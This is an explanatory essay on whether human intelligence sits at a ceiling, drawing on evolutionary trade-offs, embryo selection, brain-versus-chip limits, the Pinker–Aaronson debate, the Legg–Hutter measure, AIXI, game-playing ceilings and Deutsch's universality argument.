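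Improving one ability can also damage another. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, had a memory with no obvious limit. He complained that he was bad at recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression, so each face seemed to keep changing. People with a large working memory, who can hold more things in mind at once, more often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring.

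We should expect such trade-offs in any species that has had time to adapt. If two abilities compete for the same resources, selection settles on a balance where improving one would hurt the animal more than help it, because the other would get worse. But that balance is best only for reproducing in the animal's usual surroundings. A weakness that matters there may matter little for other work, so someone who forgets faces may still be an excellent mathematician.

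### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg turn this reasoning into a test for proposals to enhance human abilities, which they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They meant the test for drugs and other medical interventions, but it also applies to intelligence in general, where different answers suggest different upper limits.

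One possible answer is that circumstances have changed. People might now have enough food to support a larger brain that would have starved its owner on the savannah. In the notation used earlier, *C*(*i*) has fallen, so the fitness plateau has moved up.

Another answer is that evolution was selecting for something else. Bostrom and Sandberg use mathematical ability as an example. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, so a talent for calculus would have brought them few extra children, though we may value it anyway. Both answers suggest a plateau in evolutionary fitness, not a limit on intelligence.

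The remaining answers concern what evolution can do. It may not have had enough time. A mutation that increases the number of surviving offspring by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. That is most of the time our species has existed. If time was the limit, human intelligence hasn't reached a plateau or a ceiling and is still increasing.

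Evolution may also be unable to reach a much better human brain through gradual changes. The human appendix easily becomes infected, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so selection can't get rid of it by shrinking it gradually. Similarly, a much better brain might require several changes that are each harmful on their own. That would stop our lineage, but a species with a different starting point might not face the same obstacle, so this obstacle would not be a natural ceiling in the sense used here.

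Finally, biology can't build some things. Cells build with proteins in water, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could ever have produced high-performance silicon chips. If the materials that cells can make don't allow a more intelligent brain, humans might be at the natural limit, but engineers using other materials could still exceed it. Bostrom and Sandberg add that if evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means, such as a better biological brain, someone still has to explain why it didn't.

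For human intelligence, the evidence fits a plateau best. We can name specific drawbacks of greater intelligence, and several have shrunk since our ancestors lived by foraging. However, the test can't prove that a more intelligent mind is possible, because it assumes that the improvement would work. Someone who thinks humans are at the physical ceiling can answer that we haven't evolved to be more intelligent because greater intelligence is impossible.

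### Could a brain go higher?

Human brains all face roughly the same limits on energy, size at birth and wiring, yet people's abilities vary widely. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about one person in 30,000 would score above 160 if scores followed a bell curve exactly. Carlsmith treats the variation among people and among species as evidence that human-like abilities could go further.

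Brain size accounts for only a little of the difference in intelligence between people. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size statistically accounts for about 11% of the variation. Genes account for much more, but through thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect. This matters for the natural ceiling because, with so many variants, it is very unlikely that anyone has ever had most of the helpful ones.

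In a toy model, even people with exceptionally favorable genes are far from the genetic maximum. Suppose that 1,000 genetic variants affect intelligence equally, and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful form, which are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each, so the maximum is 2,000 helpful copies. The average is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × ¼), or about 22. Someone four standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 160 if only genes mattered, has about 1,089 helpful copies and 911 that could be improved.

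If the effects kept adding up, a person with every helpful form would be about 45 standard deviations above average. That isn't a realistic estimate, because some variants probably duplicate each other's effects and others would become harmful in combination. But selection can take a trait far outside its original range. Commercial meat chickens weighed more than four times as much in 2005 as in 1957, at the same age and on the same feed. They also have more leg and heart problems, the kind of trade-off we would expect from the previous sections.

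Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by testing several embryos and choosing the one with the best genetic prediction. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, the genetic part varies among full siblings with a standard deviation of 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5 points. The expected gain over an average embryo would then be 4.2 points from choosing the best of two, 11.5 from the best of ten and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. Choosing the best of ten in each of ten generations might add as many as 130 points. Selecting over generations in this way would require growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells, which scientists have done in mice.

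These figures assume that a test can measure an embryo's genetic potential almost perfectly, and the gain shrinks in proportion to the test's accuracy. With a correlation of 0.2 between prediction and potential, selecting the best of ten embryos would yield a gain of 2.3 points instead of 11.5. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated selection among ten embryos with the genetic scores then available and found a similar gain of about 2.5 points.

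Comparisons within families have since weakened the estimates in another way. Parents pass on an upbringing along with their genes, so a genetic variant can appear to raise test scores just because it is common in families that help their children do well. Siblings largely share their upbringing, and chance determines which of their parents' variants each inherits. When Laurence Howe and colleagues compared 178,086 siblings in 2022, the estimated genetic effects on schooling and cognitive ability were smaller than in comparisons between families. If genes account for 30% of the variation in IQ instead of half, the standard deviation among siblings falls to 5.8 points, and selecting the best of ten embryos with a perfect test would gain 8.9 points.

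So embryo selection would do much less today than the 2014 figures suggest, and even a gain of 11.5 points would leave most children far below the best living minds. But much of the shortfall comes from parents' limited ability to predict which embryos will become the most intelligent, rather than from a limit on brains. The genetic variation is still there, and even the most intelligent humans so far have had only some of the helpful variants. Evolution or selective breeding could therefore probably produce brains somewhat better than any that have existed. How much better depends on how soon the drawbacks would outweigh the gains, and nobody has the data to estimate that.

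### Which limits apply to machines?

The limits that birth and head size place on human brains don't apply to machines. Machines also don't have to match the speed of muscles or make one choice at a time. A language model that writes 100 words a second produces about 500 bits a second, by the same calculation used for a typist. Zheng and Meister expect machines to run at thousands of bits a second, and note that people let AI programs play StarCraft against humans only after slowing them to a human pace.

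| Limit | In the human brain | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Vanishes: a computer can fill a warehouse |
| Deliberate choices | Tens of bits a second | Vanishes |
| Speed of signals | At most a few hundred metres a second | Weakens: up to 300 million metres a second |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Weakens: millions of watts, at a price |
| Heat | Blood carries it away | Remains |
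| Data | About 4 gigabytes in a lifetime | Remains in part: more data, but less learned from each piece |

Some of the best-known comparisons exaggerate the difference between brains and chips. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock can tick two billion times, about ten million times faster. But a tick isn't equivalent to a neuron firing, because each firing neuron signals thousands of others at once, and billions of neurons work at the same time. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each passes on about one signal a second, it performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these small operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so one chip has roughly as much computing power as one brain. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, because nobody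 knows how much arithmetic it takes to imitate a synapse. The chip also uses 700 watts, about 35 times as much as the brain.

The machine's advantage is that its owners can connect many chips. Twenty million watts, a realistic amount for a large supercomputer, would run a million human brains or about 29,000 H100s, ignoring cooling. Energy still limits the machine, but the limit depends on money and power stations rather than how much food one body can digest.

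Heat is harder to escape. Chip designers largely stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot, and they added more processors instead. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Today's chips release far more than this, so they have a lot of room for improvement, but ordinary computing can't go below that minimum.

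Signal delay also remains, because nothing travels faster than light. In one tick of a two-gigahertz clock, light covers 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain, so a signal takes at least 667 ticks to cross a 100-metre building. In the five milliseconds between two firings of a very active neuron, a fast nerve signal can travel half a metre, which is more than the length of the brain. A large machine can have fast parts, but if they need to work closely together, they will spend many ticks waiting for one another's signals. A machine that ran at a neuron's pace could be the size of a country, because light can travel 1,500 kilometres in five milliseconds.

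Machines can take in far more data than people, but they seem to learn less from it. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long. At one bit per character, that is nearly 2,000 times what a person could take in over a century at 10 bits a second. Yet people learn many things from far fewer examples. No amount of processing can extract a fact that the data don't contain, so a machine, like a person, has to wait for the trial to learn how a new drug affects patients.

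### From more computation to more intelligence

These comparisons show that machines can have far more computing power than a brain. To conclude that machines can also learn and reason better, Carlsmith needs the further premise that more computation or faster communication can produce more intelligence.

Faster or larger hardware does not automatically make a mind more intelligent. A pocket calculator's circuits are already faster than neurons, and speeding them up would not make the calculator more general. Pilot whales have, by one estimate, 37 billion cortical neurons, but they have developed nothing like human science. Zheng and Meister omit two conditions when they write that machines will excel at any human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". The machine also needs a method that turns the extra computation into better thinking, and the task must not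 depend mainly on something else, such as data.

For some tasks, people have found such a method. Chess programs have typically gained about 50 to 70 Elo points each time their thinking time doubles, though the gain shrinks at the highest levels. By the formula given earlier, a 50-point gain raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 57%. Carlsmith also mentions machines' successes at calculation, games and image recognition, all of which are narrow skills.

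For general intelligence, the evidence comes mostly from brains. Brain size correlates with ability, as we would expect if capacity helped, but the correlation is weak, and some of it may come from good nutrition or health that improves both. Cantlon and Piantadosi's comparisons of monkeys, apes and children suggest that capacity made a large difference on the way to the human level. Someone who accepts all the numbers in this section but still believes that humans are the maximum has to explain why more capacity kept producing more intelligence from monkeys to us but would stop doing so at about 86 billion neurons, a number that seems to depend heavily on how much food our ancestors could find.

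## Can minds be ranked on one scale, and does the scale have a top?

More computing power can make a mind more intelligent only if some minds can be more intelligent than others. To call human intelligence the maximum, we must also be able to compare it with every other possible intelligence. There is a highest mountain because we can compare any two heights, but there is no maximum musical instrument, because a violin is neither more nor less of an instrument than a drum. If minds are like instruments in this way, it makes no sense to say that human intelligence is the maximum or that machines will exceed it.

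### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes roughly this view. In 2022 he debated it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published two exchanges on his blog. In the first, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He thinks most definitions of AGI either are circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or describe something like magic. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

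Aaronson admitted that he had no definition either and instead gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Add simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen at the same speed, and people would have little intellectual work left except to understand the results. Aaronson thinks this would clearly count as superintelligence, and that whether anyone can achieve it is therefore a question for engineers, not philosophers.

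Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s Einstein said that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and Pinker argued that a faster Einstein would only have said this sooner. Pinker also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster makes almost no difference. In his view, progress depends on searching in the right places, which requires "the quality of the intelligence, not just its raw speed".

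Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already search in the right places, because the real one did. That answers the point about search, but a faster Einstein is only a speed superintelligence, which someone who thinks human intelligence is the maximum can accept. Pinker's distinction is more useful here, because if some ways of searching for theories are better than others, then physicists can differ in the quality of their thinking, and it makes sense to ask who thinks better, at least within physics.

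The second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, began with a question from Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin. She asked why *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ scores, couldn't extend beyond the human range, given that Pinker defends it. Pinker answered that *g* only describes differences among people, much as a magazine's overall rating describes differences among cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, he argued, but nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the ratings. He also compared superintelligence with the powers of Superman, saying that no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, even though anyone can imagine them in one body.

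Pinker is right that *g* is the wrong measure, but Aaronson's reply doesn't depend on *g*. He asks what happens when machines "can do everything important that we can do, much better than we can", and he sees nothing in physics that rules this out. He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations, since these abilities seem to have nothing in common. The sceptic would have been right that each was hard to achieve, but a single device can now do them all.

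Pinker's remaining objection is practical. He had expected machines to surpass people at driving, which has a simple goal and only a few controls, but years later, in 2022, they still had not. He also doubts that anyone has a good reason to build a machine that does everything. Both points are reasons to expect slow progress, but neither makes the comparison meaningless.

### Is there a ladder of minds?

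The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that there is no evidence for the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with insects at the bottom, humans near the top and machines about to pass us. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, he says, which no person could do, but it is worse than us at other things. He thinks of every mind as a bundle of many abilities, and of the human mind as one very specific bundle that evolved to keep us alive on this planet.

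Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence presumably has a limit too, and nobody has shown that the limit is far above us. The question fits badly with the rest of his essay, which denies that there is a single scale for humans to be at the top of. On the view he prefers, each ability has its own limit, and we could be close to some limits and far below others. The claim that humans are the maximum then becomes a separate claim about each ability, and some of these claims are already false, since Kelly accepts that calculators and search engines exceed us in certain dimensions.

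His argument against superhuman general intelligence rests on trade-offs. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, and "no one entity will do all we do better". But this follows only if the machines have similar resources. A modern phone takes better photographs than the digital cameras of 2000 and calculates faster than the desktop computers of that year, although a specialist camera today takes better photographs than the phone. A general machine could surpass us without beating every specialist machine. People are generalists too, and our brains make the same trade-offs on 20 watts of power.

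### No free lunch

A mathematical result seems to support Pinker and Kelly. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well when we average their results over every possible problem, a result known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. The AI researcher François Chollet applied the theorem to human intelligence in a 2019 paper, which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*.

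A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose you see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. For each of the four possible openings, one string ends in 0 and one ends in 1, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings. If all the strings are equally likely, even the best scientist will do no better than someone who always bets against the evidence.

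Chollet doesn't conclude that everyone is equally intelligent. He points out that the theorem gives every conceivable problem the same weight, while the laws of physics make some problems far more common than others in our universe. Some minds can therefore be better than others at finding the patterns in our universe. Suppose the strings 000 and 111 each turn up 30% of the time, and the other six strings share the remaining 40% equally. Someone who guesses that the second digit will match the first is now right 73% of the time, and someone who guesses the opposite is right 27% of the time.

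The human mind is also specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. But when researchers asked for the longest route, Chollet reports, people did worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest remaining point. Yampolskiy also quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon reconnected the million fibres of a baby's optic nerve in a random order, the eye would still send the same information, but the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene.

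The no free lunch theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that humans are the maximum. If our minds suit some problems better than others, another mind might suit the problems of our universe better than ours does. Chollet himself sees "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". Yampolskiy is wrong to say that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, because a procedure for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm. But a machine could still surpass us by doing better on the problems that actually arise, which the theorem allows.

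### Ranking without a score

We can rank two minds without scoring them if one is at least as good as the other at every task and better at some. The first mind then *dominates* the second. A decathlete who wins all ten events is the better athlete under any sensible points system. If two athletes each win five events, the result depends on how many points each event is worth.

Superhuman general intelligence is close to dominance, but it requires a lead only in "nearly all" domains, so people could still disagree about whether the machine is more intelligent overall. Suppose a machine scores 10 points more than the best humans in most domains and 30 points less in the rest. The humans have the higher weighted average only if the rest get more than a quarter of the total weight. People with quite different views about which abilities matter could therefore agree that the machine was more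 intelligent, unless they cared a great deal about the domains where humans lead.

Even if Kelly is right that dolphins and parrots can't be definitively ranked by intelligence, it can still make sense to ask whether a machine could surpass us.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Pinker also complained that no logician had ever outlined what general intelligence would consist of. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had tried fifteen years earlier. They collected some 70 existing definitions, then settled on this one in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is close to Pinker's own definition but covers many environments at once.

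An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. A game of chess or a school exam can be an environment too.

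The intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.)
- μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
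- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

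The weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An intelligent person bets on the simpler rule.

Narrow machines score badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earned high rewards at chess but almost none in any other environment, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter conclude that even a very simple learning program would outscore Deep Blue.

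The measure is a definition, not a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same formula also works with a smaller set of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the measure as one of several definitions.

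### How the weights decide the order

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and three agents.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score | Score with the first two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6375 | 0.5375 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.6125 |
| Agent C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7625 | 0.7375 |

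Agent A's score is ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.5 + ⅛ × 0.5 = 0.6375, which puts it ahead of B. After the swap, B is ahead of A, although neither agent has changed. C comes first both times because it dominates the other two.

No agent can score more than 0.875, the sum of the weights, whatever their order, and perhaps none can score that much. For example, an agent might get the full reward in one environment only if its first move is left, and in another only if its first move is right. If it doesn't know which environment it is in, it can't be sure of getting the full reward in both.

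In the real measure, the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of a translator between them, but each bit of change doubles or halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of language matters. In one possible environment, a particular first action brings the full reward forever, and any other first action brings nothing forever. If the language gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the right action scores more than 0.999, and every other agent scores less than 0.001. With a suitable language, even an agent that does nothing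 scores very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Dominance doesn't solve the problem if every computable environment counts. For any agent, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish anything else. Leike and Hutter use this to prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments.

However, Leike and Hutter themselves call these languages unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the choice of language could change how agents rank, but they expected it to make little difference among highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of which languages count as natural for this purpose, so there is no objective ranking of minds across all conceivable worlds. But we can ignore most of those worlds when comparing minds in our own,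 because nobody needs to cope with a universe that rewards one arbitrary first move and punishes all others.

### AIXI, the agent at the top

For any choice of weights, there is an agent with the highest possible score. Hutter defined this agent in 2000 and named it *AIXI*. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that made that observation likely. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one.

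Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K*. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that fits the observations, a machine would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. The planning would be impractical anyway, because with ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ ways to choose the next twenty.

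Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes, for example by storing AIXI's first million choices in a table. But if rewards count over an unlimited future, no computable agent matches it. So for every computable agent, there is a better computable one. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, even the best human is not the maximum on this scale.

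This conclusion is limited, because the better agent might score only a trillionth more, and its table might not fit inside the observable universe. The proof covers only which programs exist mathematically, not whether physics would allow anyone to run them.

Legg and Hutter thought it hard to know how far humans are below the top. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so in other environments we might do no better than some learning programs. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers the possibility that we are already close to the top, and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." Behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to make sense when we consider the right goal, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem.

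He doubts it because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. From this he extrapolates to something more intelligent than humans. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a series of improvements where it ends.

### Scales with and without a top number

The Legg–Hutter score has an upper limit partly because its inventors chose to limit the rewards. Other measures of the same performance have no limit. For example, a system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in ten tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. Accuracy can't go above 100%, but the number of tasks per failure can grow indefinitely.

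In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar pair of measures to warn about claims of unlimited progress. A machine whose average time between failures goes to infinity has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. It may still lack other abilities, and another machine might handle much harder tasks.

Ord also points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. The best chess program of 2024 had a rating 26% higher than Carlsen's peak, and the same gap makes it about 80 times as strong on the basic measure.

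Changing the units in this way doesn't change who is ahead, so it can't turn a ceiling into something a mind could exceed. But it affects the claim that machines could be *much* more intelligent than we are, because the meaning of "much" depends on the units. In practice, the consequences of a lead may matter more than its size. Hutter compares this to a race, where a fraction of a second can decide who wins everything.

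### Problems that defeat any mind

Some problems are so hard that no mind could solve them fully, which might put the ceiling lower than the mathematics of AIXI suggests. One reason is that the work needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, a point Pinker used against the faster Einstein. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through several cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost two years for 20 cities. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could manage only 22 cities.

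But checking every route is a bad way to find the shortest one. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of points, which limits what speed alone can achieve, but better methods can still help a lot. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem of this kind quickly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, that limit applies to every mind. Even so, we have no reason to think that humans have already found the best possible methods.

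Chaos also limits prediction, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. Suppose an error starts at size *e*, doubles every τ days and ruins the forecast when it reaches size *E*. The forecast is then useful for τ × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. If errors double every two days, measurements that are ten times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 6.6 days.

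The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, and that the limit is about two weeks. Forecasts are already useful for around ten days. People with computers are therefore fairly close to the limit on this task, and even a superintelligence could not predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

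Physics limits computation, but at a level far above the brain. By Landauer's principle, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, while its synapses pass on perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second at most. Even if imitating one signal took a thousand erasures, a computer at the limit could imitate at least 7,000 times as many signals with the same power. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, although it would have to turn entirely into energy.

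These figures support Chalmers's impression that human processing is nowhere near the physical limits. But they apply only to the amount of computation, and performance on a task like predicting the weather can reach its ceiling long before computing power reaches its physical limit.

### Six places where progress could stop

Ord discusses ceilings because he wants to know where an intelligence explosion would end. He lists six kinds of limit that could stop it.

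| What sets the limit | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and can't predict some systems |
| Resources | Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it is slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
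| Training data | The available data lack much of the information needed for some skills |
| The first AI | It may have limitations that stop the process early |

Only the limit on intelligence itself applies to every possible mind. The resource limit depends on how much matter and energy a civilisation can reach. The other limits come from particular ways of building AI, so they would determine the practical ceiling only if nobody could find a better way.

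If AI stopped improving at about the human level, a shortage of data would be a plausible explanation, especially for systems that learn mainly from what people have written. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks where a computer can check the answer automatically, and that performance may level off where it can't. Some people would see a slowdown at that level as evidence that human intelligence is the maximum, but engineers would first have to rule out these other causes.

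### Noughts and crosses, draughts and Go

Games differ in how close humans come to the best possible play. Hutter uses noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a miniature world where the meaning of intelligence is beyond dispute. Many children learn the best strategy, which never loses, and no superintelligence could play better.

| Game | Possible positions | How close are the best people to perfect play? |
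|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | They play perfectly |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 5 × 10²⁰ | Very close |
| Chess | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | Well below the best programs |
| Go | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Well below the best programs |

People can also be near the ceiling in a difficult game such as draughts. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player on record, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has done the same for chess or Go. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

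In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win easily. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Before 2016, it would have been reasonable to guess that the best professionals were nearly perfect, because people had played Go for more than two thousand years.

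Even Go programs can't be ranked perfectly on one scale. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, one of the best programs, with a strategy that another computer had found. The strategy would not work on a competent human. The program was far better than Pelrine against ordinary opponents, but it had a weakness he could exploit. It was superhuman, yet it was far from perfect and could not reliably beat every human.

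For humans to be at the ceiling of general intelligence, most of the tasks that matter would have to resemble noughts and crosses or draughts. Some tasks are like that, and a better mind could only match us on them. Nobody can expect to win more than a third of rock, paper, scissors games against an opponent who plays at random, and nobody can add two small numbers more correctly than a careful adult. Science and engineering seem unlikely to be like this, because people keep finding better theories and designs.

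We can't easily tell from human performance alone whether a ceiling is near. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed for 66 years, as we might expect if the players had reached the limit of the game. Their play began to improve soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

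## Could another mind understand what no human ever could?

Professional Go players could study the programs that beat them and learn moves they had not found themselves. Perhaps all knowledge can be learned this way. A machine might discover things centuries before we would have, yet a person with enough time and help could learn to understand everything it understood. Humans would then be at the maximum in what they could understand, even if machines were far better in other respects.

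David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks humans have *universality*, meaning that we can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. He denies that any mind can be above ours in *kind*, able to grasp an idea forever closed to us, but he can accept that some might be far above ours in *amount*, thinking faster, remembering more or making fewer mistakes.

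### From computers to explanations

Deutsch gave a compact version of his argument to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast episode. Together with the book, it goes roughly like this:

1. A human brain can run any program that any computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. People can add speed and memory by building machines, so they never have to remain behind another mind in either.
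3. The ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and humans have it.
4. Everything in nature has an explanation.
5. So no other mind could understand anything that humans could not.

Step 1 relies on Turing-completeness, an idea from computer science. In 1936 Turing imagined a machine that works along a strip of paper divided into squares. It reads the symbol in one square, and a table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and what it does next. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its strip contains a description of that machine. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can do the same, given unlimited time and memory. All Turing-complete systems can run the same programs, so they differ only in speed and storage. A person with a pencil can follow Turing's rules, so people seem to be Turing-complete.

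For step 2, Deutsch points out that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He also argues that even if mathematical insight or love depends on special brain tissue, a person born without that tissue could in principle gain the ability by having a device fitted. The tissue would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that calculated and delivered the same signals could replace it.

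Step 3 is what Deutsch calls a jump to universality, in which a small change to a system removes a limit on what it can do. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits whose value depends on their position are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations. He admits that there could conceivably be several levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that humans reached them all at once.

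Step 4 is a claim about the world, not about minds. The physicist Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, reports that Deutsch thinks all regularities in nature have explanations, so if we fail to solve a problem, it is because we haven't acquired the right knowledge.

### Could some truths be closed to us?

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some problems will always be beyond human understanding. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to something if it can never form the concepts needed to understand it. A dog is cognitively closed to prime numbers, and McGinn believes that humans are cognitively closed to how brains produce consciousness.

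According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), McGinn argues that people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. This works for boiling water, which we can explain by the motion of its molecules. He thinks it can't work for consciousness, because conscious states don't come from parts of the brain in that way. He doesn't regard consciousness as supernatural, or even as an especially hard problem in itself, and thinks a differently built mind might find the answer easy.

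The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits which thoughts it can have. That would apply to machines and extraterrestrials as well as to us, so each kind of mind might be unable to understand something that another could.

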